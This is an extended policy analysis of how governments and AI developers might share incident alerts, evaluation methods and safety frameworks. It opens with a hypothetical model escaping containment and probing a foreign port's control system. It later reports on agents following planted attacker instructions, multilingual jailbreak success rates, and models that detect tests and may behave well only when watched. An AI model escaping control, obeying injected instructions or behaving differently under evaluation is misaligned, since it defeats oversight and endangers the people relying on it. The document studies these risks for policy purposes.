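Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one side could misread a technical event, according to a summary by EconoTimes. For example, an American developer might discover that a model has escaped from its test environment, rented servers in Guangzhou and started probing the control system of a nearby port. The port's engineers could see that American software was attacking them, but they couldn't tell whether it was an accident or a military operation.

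An incident channel has the limited purpose of letting somebody in Washington reach somebody in Beijing who has the authority to act. Both have to recognise the event as serious enough to report. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that designated contacts, a scheme for classifying incidents and emergency procedures would help clarify facts and intentions. He thought none of this required strategic trust in advance.

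The message itself could supply some of the missing trust. If the Americans send the addresses of the rented servers, the time of the escape and instructions for shutting the model out, Chinese engineers can check the addresses on their own networks within minutes. A real attacker would ruin the operation by sending such a message, so it is a costly signal in the strict sense. An assurance that the attack was an accident, with no technical details, would persuade nobody, because a real attacker could send it without harming the operation.

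The countries would still need to choose a threshold for alerts. Suppose their developers have 400 containment failures a year, four of which threaten the other country. If Beijing and Washington reported every failure, they would exchange more than one alert a day, and staff would soon stop reading them carefully because 99% would be unimportant. If they reported a failure only once a model had reached a system in the other country, they might exchange ten alerts a year, including three of the four serious cases, but they would miss the fourth or learn of it late. EconoTimes found no public statement of which incidents count, who will staff the channel or what should follow an alert.

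A direct line can also fail for ordinary reasons. In 1999, after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Regular drills would be a good sign that the two governments intend to use the new channel, because drills take up officials' time every year, far more than an announcement does.

Washington might not know about the escape. California's incident reports go to a state office, no federal law sets a reporting deadline, and under the accord's four commitments, reports go to a committee of the company's own board. Lim and Kok point out that the alert proposal doesn't involve the private sector. The accord could have filled that gap with a fifth commitment, to tell the federal government immediately about any model that escapes.

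A shared testing standard might have revealed the danger before the escape, but it would have required far more from both governments.

| | Incident channel | Shared testing standard |
|---|---|---|
| What the governments must agree on | Which events are serious enough to report | The hazard, the test, the elicitation method and how to interpret the score |
| What they must reveal | Facts about one event | Methods, and possibly the abilities of unreleased models |
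| Access to the other country's models | None | Needed to repeat a test |
| How one side checks the other | Partly by examining its own networks | By repeating the test or trusting foreign evaluators |
| Time available | Minutes or hours | Weeks or months |

Chinese evaluators could test the American model themselves only with access that MacCarthy and Schonander consider politically out of reach. If they relied on an American report instead, they would have to trust CAISI or the NSA to describe accurately the abilities of a model that could attack Chinese ports. American officials would face the same problem with a report from Shanghai.

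Singer's proposal for the talks is narrower and more practical. The two sides would discuss how to organise the teams that attack a model to find its flaws, but would not share the prompts that make it disclose sensitive data or specialist knowledge of subjects such as biology. MacCarthy and Schonander similarly favour parallel work, in which each country improves its own tests whatever the other does. The two countries' methods could become more alike this way, although neither government would accept the other's results.

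The channel could help with this later if the two governments use it. To decide which incidents to report, they would have to agree on what counts as a serious loss of control, and evaluators need the same definition before they can build a test for it. Each alert would then add a real case that both countries had examined. Yuyuan Tantian similarly argues that nobody can learn how the risks develop without accumulating cases, which requires reports.

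## Experiment: what joint testing by national institutes has shown

To share a testing standard, the United States and China would each have to repeat the other's tests or trust them. Nine countries and the European Union, which are on much better terms, have already tried testing models together. They published reports on three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, and these are the closest thing to experimental evidence on convergence on shared standards.

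The ten belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members adopted the present name in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became coordinator. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes the change as a shift from a narrower focus on institutional safety frameworks to rigorous, comparable measurement.

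The network's members don't necessarily want the same things from it. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American member, CAISI, takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The network's new name probably made it easier for the US government to stay, since the government had already dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute.

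### One model, three scores

In the pilot exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, which Meta had released openly. They used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports the results.

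| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first results | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| GSM8K, after corrections | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| SQuAD2.0 (F1 score, out of 100) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On the maths test, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same eight. Their first scores still differed by 6.5 percentage points. The teams exchanged code and output logs, and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how much they allowed the model to write. Once they had aligned these, the largest gap was 1.6 points.

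On the reading test, the American score was 9.4 points higher than the British one, although nobody had made a mistake. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the British and Singaporean teams gave it basic instructions. The stated margins of error, only 0.3 and 0.4 points, cover chance variation in the model's answers, not the evaluators' choice of prompt.

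The United States also ran a knowledge test in 14 languages. The model did far better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, but the worked examples were all in English, which may have widened the gap.

The institutes chose easy public tests for the pilot because they wanted to study the process, so the scores don't measure danger. The pilot is still the best evidence on whether independent institutes would reach the same result, because in the later exercises one institute ran most of the language tests and the others graded the output.

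### Graders who disagree

One part of the second exercise, published in February 2025, tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in English also refuse them in other languages. Singapore and Japan led this part. Britain led a separate part on cybersecurity, for which Korea AISI lists the hacking test Cybench. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) is the full report on the language tests.

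Singapore tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The English set had 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, and the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts in all. A third model rated each answer as acceptable or not, then human graders checked the ratings. According to the human graders, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%.

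The AI judge disagreed with the human graders in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In four of the ten languages, the figure was 5% or less. The Japanese institute's detailed tables show that a low overall rate of disagreement can hide many missed bad answers. On one set of 400 Japanese prompts, the human graders rejected 81 of the first model's answers, and the AI judge caught 41 of these. For the second model, the humans rejected 30 answers and the judge caught 11. The judge and the humans therefore disagreed about the acceptability of the second model's answers in only 19 of 400 cases, or just under 5%, even though the judge missed nearly two-thirds of the bad ones. The judge never rejected an answer that the humans accepted, so relying on it would have made both models look safer than they were.

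The true disagreement between the judge and the human graders may be larger, because the graders could see the judge's verdicts and may have deferred to some of them. The graders also disagreed with one another. In Korea, four reviewers often gave different verdicts, and one reviewer sometimes changed a verdict on a second reading. A French and an English grader read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, and only the French grader thought the answer was detailed enough to act on.

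Some disagreements came from differences in national law rather than from the graders. One prompt concerned free use of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but Vij and colleagues note that the poem's copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so the Canadian grader no longer considered the prompt a test of malicious use. Better instructions for graders would not make such a prompt a valid test in every country.

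The exercise also showed why countries might want to cooperate even if their scores never match. In Japan's run, attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. An institute that tested only in English would have missed most of that weakness.

### Agents, tools and broken tests

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and use tools such as email or a web browser. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led one part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the other, on cybersecurity.

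The first part gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The languages now included Hindi but no longer Cantonese or Malay. Some tasks were plainly criminal, and an agent passed these by refusing. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing an attacker's instructions. Depending on the language, the larger model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks and the smaller one 14% to 35%. Two AI judges disagreed with the human graders in 15% to 41% of cases, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

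These pass rates measure competence as well as safety, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not work the tools. In about 30% of the harmless English tasks, the agent could not do the work. Incompetence may also have made agents look safer in Farsi, where they sometimes resisted an attacker's instructions better than in English. The Canadian analysts suspected that the agents were simply worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

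The figures are also imprecise. With 156 tasks and a single run, a pass rate of 46% has a 95% confidence interval of about 8 percentage points either way, so many of the gaps between languages could be due to chance. The report also gives two English baselines for the larger model, a pass rate of 57.1% in the Canadian chapter and 60% in the French chapter, perhaps because unclassifiable answers were treated differently.

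In the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on 40 professional-level hacking puzzles from Cybench and 79 easier ones from Intercode. They changed one setting at a time, which makes this the most carefully controlled of the joint tests. In one set of baseline runs, the models solved about 10% and 8% of the Cybench puzzles, and 68% and 57% of the Intercode ones. Different prompts and missing tools had little effect on success overall. More randomness in the output lowered one model's success rate but hardly affected the other's, although the report's analysis and summary differ on which model was which.

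The choice of statistic mattered more. The institutes gave each model ten attempts at every puzzle, and one model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not on others. Averaging over all attempts would give that model a lower score than counting the puzzles it solved at least once. The count seems more relevant to crime, since a criminal who can keep trying needs only one success.

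Some puzzles were faulty. The instructions for one called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Signs of technical faults appeared in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. Institutes that shared such a test could agree on the results and still underestimate the model's abilities.

Singapore and South Korea followed up on part of this work without the rest of the Network. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), they examined how agents handle passwords and other sensitive data in 12 routine tasks with no attacker involved, such as preparing for a new employee.

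### Who ran the tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did in the three exercises. The pilot report names only its three leaders, although other members gave advice.

| Member | Pilot, 2024 | Languages and cyber, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran the model | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
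| UK | Led and ran the model | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| US | Led and ran the model | Commented on the cyber analysis | Did not take part |
| Japan | Not named | Led and ran models | Graded and analysed |
| Australia | Not named | Ran models | Ran models |
| France | Not named | Supplied a cyber test and graded | Supplied tasks and ran models |
| South Korea | Not named | Translated and graded | Ran models |
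| EU | Not named | Commented on the analysis | Ran models |
| Canada | Not named | Translated and graded | Translated and graded |
| Kenya | Not named | Graded | Wrote tasks and graded |

Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring rules. Adan and colleagues argue that taking part in an evaluation doesn't give a country authority over it. They acknowledge that published reports can't show whether Canada and Kenya chose their roles. Either way, an institute that has never run the models will find it hard to check a foreign result. This matters for mutual recognition, because the institute would have to accept the result on trust or reject it.

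The United States led the pilot but did not take part in the agent test, although the cybersecurity part of that test used CAISI's version of Cybench. Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise by the Network after the agent test, so the country with most of the leading developers has not taken part in a published Network test since early 2025. It has stayed in the Network, though. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting in December 2025, and its draft guidelines became a basis for what the members wrote next. American officials have recently had more influence on the Network's written methods than on its experiments.

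### What the members have agreed on paper

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of consensus. Besides clear objectives, quality checks and separate reports, AISI's list includes transparent and repeatable methods, headline findings that non-specialists can follow, results that are statistically sound and apply outside the laboratory, and attention to different languages and cultures. Transparency mattered in the pilot because the three institutes could explain their maths scores only by comparing records.

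The members also left five questions open. Individual institutes have since proposed answers to three, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France advises evaluators with little money to start from the decision that a test will inform. Canada recommends being open about methods but withholding dangerous data and jailbreaking techniques. Singapore wrote about how to test whole AI systems. Each paper is by a single member, so the Network as a whole hasn't necessarily adopted its proposals.

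The Network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and released its first detailed guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing tests with automatic scoring. It leaves out agents, attempts to break safeguards, experiments on whether a model helps people do dangerous things, and the interpretation of results. The imaginary hacking trial of model M, in which it had to reach files on simulated networks, would be mostly out of scope because M was acting as an agent. A simpler test of M shows how the procedure works:

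1. **Purpose.** The evaluator wants evidence on whether M could help attackers, and decides to measure one narrow ability, spotting a security flaw in a page of code. It also writes down what this omits, such as exploiting the flaw.
2. **Choice of test.** It surveys the public tests and picks one with 250 code samples. It reads some of them, checks that leading models don't already score near 100%, and looks for signs that M saw the answers in training. Professional programmers score 60%.
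3. **Protocol.** M will explain each flaw in its own words, and an AI judge will mark the explanation against written criteria. Every model faces the same judge and criteria, but the prompt may vary, because one that suits another model could hide what M can do.
4. **Split.** The evaluator sets aside 5 samples for exploring, 185 for tuning and 60 for the final score.
5. **Elicitation.** On the tuning samples, better instructions and longer reasoning raise M's score from 41% to 57%. The evaluator records every setting it tried, whether M's safeguards were on and which provider ran M.
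6. **Check on the judge.** People mark a sample of the answers, and the evaluator compares their marks with the judge's.
7. **Run.** After a small trial, M gets one attempt at each of the 60 final samples. More attempts would show how much its answers vary, but would cost more. The evaluator keeps complete logs.
8. **Debugging.** The transcripts show that M looked up three answers online, so the evaluator cuts off its internet access and repeats the run.
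9. **Report.** M finds the flaw in 33 of the 60 samples, or 55%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 42% to 68%.

The Network considers adjusting a prompt to the same questions that produce the final score one of the most common and most serious mistakes. The split in step 4 prevents this, but it leaves only 60 samples for the final score, which widens the margin to about 13 points from the 6 that all 250 samples would have given. The interval includes the professionals' 60%, so the evaluator can't tell whether M is better or worse than they are. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and with a very large test an evaluator could set aside a smaller share for tuning.

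A second institute could follow all nine steps with a different prompt, provider and judge, and report 48%. The two institutes could probably use their records to explain why their results differed, as the pilot teams did. That would be considerably better than having two unexplained numbers, but they would still not have a common result.

### Why comparable results remain hard to get

Testing a model costs more when it is allowed to produce more text. In the agent exercise, doubling the limit per puzzle from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words) hardly increased the models' success. Those models were weak, and Seah and colleagues warned that more capable ones might benefit. The July guidance cites later British work on hacking tasks in which models succeeded more often with larger token budgets. A well-funded institute may therefore find more danger in a model than a poorly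 funded institute using the same test. The guidance leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice, which is likely to matter most to the Network's smaller members.

Institutes may not be testing the same model. Cloud providers can run one model in different ways, for instance by storing its numbers less precisely to save money, and this can change its capabilities. Evaluators should therefore compare early results with the developer's own, although this makes them slightly less independent.

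Models can also recognise a test. In the English part of the agent exercise, graders found at least seven cases in which an agent seemed to know that it was in a simulation. One agent was asked to invent a person and apply for a social security number, and it complied while describing the task as an exercise. It might have refused if it had believed the request was real, so recognising the test may have made it look more dangerous than it was. A model that behaves well only when watched would instead look safer than it was.

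Suppose that a model takes a harmful action in 5% of tasks when it recognises a test and in 20% when it doesn't. It recognises one institute's crude simulation as a test in 60% of tasks, and another's realistic one in 10%. The first institute will measure a harmful-action rate of 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11%, and the second 18.5%, without either making a scoring error. Correcting for this isn't simple, because the Network warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers don't yet know how to measure that.

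Secret tests conflict with the Network's principle that others should be able to repeat an evaluation. The classified American cyber benchmarks are the extreme case. Canada's proposal to publish methods and withhold dangerous data is a sensible compromise. Two institutes could also keep separate secret tests and each run its own on the same open model from time to time. If their scores diverged, they would know that the tests no longer measured the same thing, without seeing each other's questions.

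Finally, a test becomes saturated when the best models all score so highly that it can't tell them apart. The members already thought this was probably true of the pilot's maths and reading tests when they chose them in 2024. Reaching agreement takes longer than saturation. The Network discussed automated evaluations in December 2025 and published its guidance seven months later, with agents still left for future work. A standard that names a particular test could be out of date before every member has adopted it, so it would be safer to specify how to choose and replace tests. That approach would leave institutes more room to differ.

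### From a shared method to a release decision

The models named in the joint reports were already public, so the exercises could not influence decisions about their release. Britain and the United States went further as a pair in late 2024, when their institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, covering biology, hacking and software development. The institutes ran separate, complementary tests. This is an efficient way to look for dangers, but it provides little evidence on whether both institutes would have given a model the same score.

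Governments need some agreement on method before they can share a threshold, because the same threshold can lead to opposite decisions on the same answers if they are graded differently. Suppose two regulators both block any model that gives unacceptable answers to more than 15% of the 400 Japanese prompts. One relies on the AI judge, which rejected 41 of the first model's answers, or about 10%, and approves the model. The other relies on the human graders, who rejected 81, or about 20%, and blocks it.

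If two institutes both used human graders, any remaining disagreement between them would be about acceptable risk, not measurement. American policy shows that a government can want agreement on measurement without wanting shared limits. CAISI helped write the Network's principles on testing in the same year US officials urged the G20 not to create new AI rules. The US government apparently sees no contradiction in this, because a common test imposes no duties on anyone who fails it.

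Shared findings don't settle a release decision either. Anthropic says neither British nor American evaluators found a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 before its launch, yet the US government cut off foreign users three days after it.

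## Observation: whether companies carry one set of safety practices across borders

Developers could make safety practices somewhat more similar across countries, even though governments have not negotiated shared standards. A company that tests a model once, follows one safety policy and sells the same version everywhere brings its practices into every market. The large American developers do this to some extent, and a few now write European and Californian requirements into policies that cover all their frontier models. The American developers agree much less on how dangerous a model must be before they withhold it. The leading Chinese developers have published no comparable policies.

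### Scores on the White House pledges

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the eight pledges of 2023, which Apple signed in July 2024. They divided the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if it had published evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

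The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government. Eleven companies scored zero on the pledge to protect model weights. The abstract gives the average for that pledge as 17% and the results section as 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores. Three companies met two of the pledge's three indicators and two others can have met only one each, which makes 8 points out of a possible 48.

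A low score may reflect secrecy more than neglect, especially on security, where a company has good reason not to publish details. Some high scores are also misleading, because companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. Wang and colleagues also couldn't tell what the companies would have done without the pledges.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed in September, probably because all six forum members signed in July. The only other July signatory, Inflection, scored 37%. The forum may have spread good practice among its members, or large companies may publish more. Each company has a single score for all its operations, so the study can't show whether a company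 behaves differently abroad.

### Who published what they promised in Seoul

The Seoul commitments of 2024 required each company to publish a written safety framework. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found that the number was still 12 nine months later.

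| Developer | Signed in Seoul | Public safety framework | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI (US) | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| xAI (US) | Yes | Yes | Signed the safety chapter only |
| Meta (US) | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Mistral (France) | Yes | No | Signed |
| Zhipu (China) | Yes | No | Not signed |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek (China) | No | No | Not signed |

Three Chinese companies (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) accepted American wording when they signed the Seoul text and promised to publish a safety framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that none had done so. The lack of a published framework doesn't prove that these companies, or Mistral, run no tests. As a signatory of the EU Code, Mistral would have to give the EU's AI Office a framework for any model with systemic risk, but it would not have to publish the full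 text.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They rated each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving firm promises higher scores than phrases like "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could score much higher without inventing new methods.

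Companies with similar total scores can also have different arrangements. OpenAI scored 33% overall and Anthropic scored 34%, but Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive responsible for risk and 10% for having an advisory committee, while OpenAI scored 0% and 90%.

These scores are for documents, and a company can fail to follow a good one. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Their employer, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. They disclosed this, but it is a reason to treat the ranking with caution. Another assessor, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI put Meta one point ahead.

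### The same headings, different thresholds

METR found that all 12 frameworks included safeguards for releasing a model, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Eleven covered the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds and nine gave conditions for halting a release, but only seven committed the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. Nearly all the frameworks addressed biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA listed manipulation as a risk.

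The thresholds are harder to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the companies' wording on cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, while Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model's help would lead to additional expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic's voluntary policy has no cyber threshold. Its 2025 version listed the danger but left the threshold undecided, and the February 2026 version dropped the category.

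Suppose a model can carry out such an attack alone but is so expensive to run that it would add only 50 attacks a year. If a fifth of them succeeded and each success cost the victim $1 million, the expected harm would be $10 million a year (50 × 0.2 × $1 million). The model would cross OpenAI's threshold, but Google DeepMind could reasonably decide that the harm was not severe. Anterola and colleagues propose converting all such thresholds into expected harm, adjusted for how widely the company releases the model. For cyberattacks, they could do the conversion only with rough, illustrative figures, and they found too little evidence on biological weapons to give any number.

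Companies also measure a model's contribution against different baselines. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely" enable an attack, so its model could stay below the threshold if a rival's model had the same ability.

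Suppose novices complete a dangerous laboratory task 10% of the time with the tools of 2021, 30% with the best model already on sale, and 35% with a new model. The new model adds 25 percentage points compared with the 2021 tools, but only 5 compared with the best model on sale. If ten successive releases each added 5 points, the total rise would be 50 points, but companies that compared each release only with the one before would never record a rise of more than 5. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that comparisons with earlier models can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal.

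### Promises that depend on rivals

Several companies have gone further and reserved the right to relax their safeguards in response to competitors. According to Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allows the company to justify a release on the grounds that it adds little risk relative to competitors. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed weaker safeguards if rivals lacked equivalent ones and Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. The February 2026 version dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. The passage on delays that Zhu quotes applies when Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors.

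The companies have a serious argument for these clauses. A developer that stops alone loses customers, and the danger remains if somebody else releases a similar model. Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind says its measures will protect society only if other organisations provide similar protection, as Anterola and colleagues report. But the clauses make the companies' standards depend on one another, so if one company lowers its safeguards, others may follow without breaking any promise.

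That company could be in a country with no rules on the subject. The release of a powerful model in Hangzhou could therefore lead a developer in San Francisco to weaken a safeguard, without any change in American law. California can fine a large developer for violating its own framework, but a developer that used such a clause would presumably still be complying with the framework.

### How the promises have changed

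Zhu compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks, looking for changes that affected what a commitment required. Of 306 such changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. The companies also added 173 new commitments. If these count as improvements, those 230 make up just under half of all the changes.

For 64% of the changes, the company did not say in its published account which commitment had changed and in what direction. For 30%, it did not mention even the relevant group of commitments. These figures exclude xAI, which published no account of any of its revisions, and changes that Anthropic had marked up in full in published comparisons of the old and new texts.

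Zhu designed the rules for classifying changes and settled the disputed cases. The only independent coders were versions of Anthropic's model Claude. Agreement was good on whether a commitment had become weaker but lower on whether the company had announced the change, so the 75% is more reliable than the 64%.

Legal requirements seem to have influenced some revisions, and not always towards stricter practice. Microsoft used to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months. In 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve, citing "regulatory obligations". The EU Code requires a review at least once a year, so the legal minimum may have led Microsoft to review its framework less often.

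In June 2026 xAI dropped a numerical limit on how often a model could be dishonest in a particular test. It replaced the limit with a general standard of acceptable "systemic risk", a term from the AI Act. The new wording is closer to European law but harder for an outsider to check. The EU Code's safety chapter, which xAI has signed, requires measurable risk tiers.

California law has required large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks since January 2026. Zhu found that companies failed to identify 60% of changes in three revisions made before then and 67% in five made since. That is too few revisions to conclude that the law made things worse, but there is no sign yet that it helped.

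### Who signed the EU Code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, fewer than the 26 initial signatories that Euronews (2025) reported. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among them. Many of the others are small companies that the safety chapter doesn't cover, because it applies only to models with systemic risk.

Anthropic said it signed the Code because the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability. Companies also had practical incentives to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, because signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Bertuzzi also reported that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

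Meta refused to sign because it thought the Code would hold back innovation, and said Europe had chosen "the wrong path", Euronews reported. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the rest, on transparency and copyright, "overreach", according to TechInformed. No Chinese company signed.

Refusing to sign the Code has made less difference than the headlines suggested, because Meta still has to meet the AI Act's duties by other means. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in Europe, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that when the AI Office sent those requests, it expected providers either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. He dates the requests to 24 August 2026, a week earlier than The Next Web did.

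Meta's conduct also fits the view that signing the Code matters less than the law behind it. Meta's 2026 framework added 57 commitments, more than any other revision Zhu examined, but it also weakened the company's response to high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

### One document for Sacramento and Brussels

Anthropic provides the clearest evidence of a de facto Brussels effect, in which European rules spread through a company's own documents. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its voluntary policy, to comply with California's SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". The announcement listed the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. By July 2026, the company's description of the framework also included harmful manipulation.

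California's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention manipulation, but Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists it among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address in Europe. In its compliance framework, Anthropic also promises to publish justified changes within 30 days, in words that Zhu traces to the Californian law. The framework therefore contains a distinctive requirement from each place, and Anthropic says it covers its frontier models in general, not only those it sells in Europe or California.

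This is good evidence that Anthropic assesses its models for manipulation wherever it sells them. It is weaker evidence that users in Tokyo get the same safeguards as users in Paris, since a company can test a model once and then apply different filters in different countries. The compliance framework also covers cyberattacks, for which Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold. Legal duties may therefore have led the company to make a commitment on a risk that its voluntary policy had left unsettled. Outsiders will have difficulty finding out when each risk was added to the framework, because Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions.

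The best evidence against a single worldwide practice would be models that developers delayed or withheld in one region because of its safety rules. Zhu and Stelling and colleagues studied documents rather than release dates, so such delays would not appear in their results. Dividing the market can be difficult. In June 2026, an order to block foreigners led Anthropic to cut off everyone. But blocking a country is easier than checking nationality, so a developer could still launch late in Europe.

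### Law, copying or the same advisers

The basic form of these frameworks is older than both the EU Code and SB 53, so it cannot have come from either. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September, nearly two years before the Code. Companies influenced legislators first in this case, and Anthropic described SB 53 as formalising practices that responsible developers already followed.

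Some people and organisations also advise more than one company or government. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, is a partner of Britain's AI Security Institute, and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a free template based mainly on the EU Code and partly on existing company policies. If a Korean developer adopted it, the result would look like the Brussels effect even if the developer had no European customers. Rishi Bommasani, one of Wang's co-authors, worked on both the EU Code and Californian policy.

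Comparing developers that a law covers with developers that it doesn't could separate these explanations. Suppose that within a year of a new European rule, eight of ten covered developers start testing for manipulation, and so do six of ten that sell nothing in Europe. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the rule would explain at most two of the eight, and copying or shared advice would more likely explain the rest. But there are too few frontier developers for a clean comparison, and almost all the large ones sell in Europe.

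Unusual details and their timing are more promising evidence of why companies adopt the same practices. Law is the most likely cause when a company adopts a requirement found in only one jurisdiction shortly before a deadline there. Anthropic's addition of manipulation to its compliance framework fits this pattern, since the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. But Google DeepMind and NVIDIA had already listed the risk in 2025, and NVIDIA is not on the Commission's list of signatories, so Anthropic could also have been following other companies. If a company copied a rival, its policy should contain the rival's particular wording or thresholds, including parts that no law requires. If companies used the same evaluators, their test designs should be similar even when their published policies are quite different.

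If Congress overrode SB 53, that would be a stronger test. If Anthropic still published and justified changes to its safety framework within 30 days, something other than the law would be sustaining the practice. Researchers could also measure the safeguards directly by sending the same dangerous requests to one model through European, American and Japanese accounts and comparing the refusals.

Enforcement may offer another opportunity to observe this. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026. If either company now changes how it contains models during testing, the change will affect every country where it operates. But American regulators and customers have also been asking about such incidents, so only the company's correspondence with the Commission might show whether the Commission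 prompted the change.

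## Historical comparison: how other industries came to share safety standards

Governments have been writing rules for frontier AI for only about three years, which is too short to show whether a shared standard would last. They have coordinated for decades on banking, aviation, medicines and sensitive exports. In all four fields, they share some decisions and keep others for themselves.

### Banking: two countries set the terms

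A bank's capital is the money, mainly from shareholders, that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. In the early 1980s the nine largest American banks had lent 140% of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, which then could not make the payments. Congress wanted the banks to hold more capital. According to Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*, the banks objected that this would help their Japanese rivals, so Congress tied the higher requirements to an international agreement.

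In 1984 Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, suggested a common 5% minimum for bank capital to other central bankers, who rejected it (Amrein, 2024, *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation*). American regulators then negotiated with Britain alone, and the two countries announced a joint proposal on 8 January 1987. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) expressed hope that other countries, "notably Japan", could follow.

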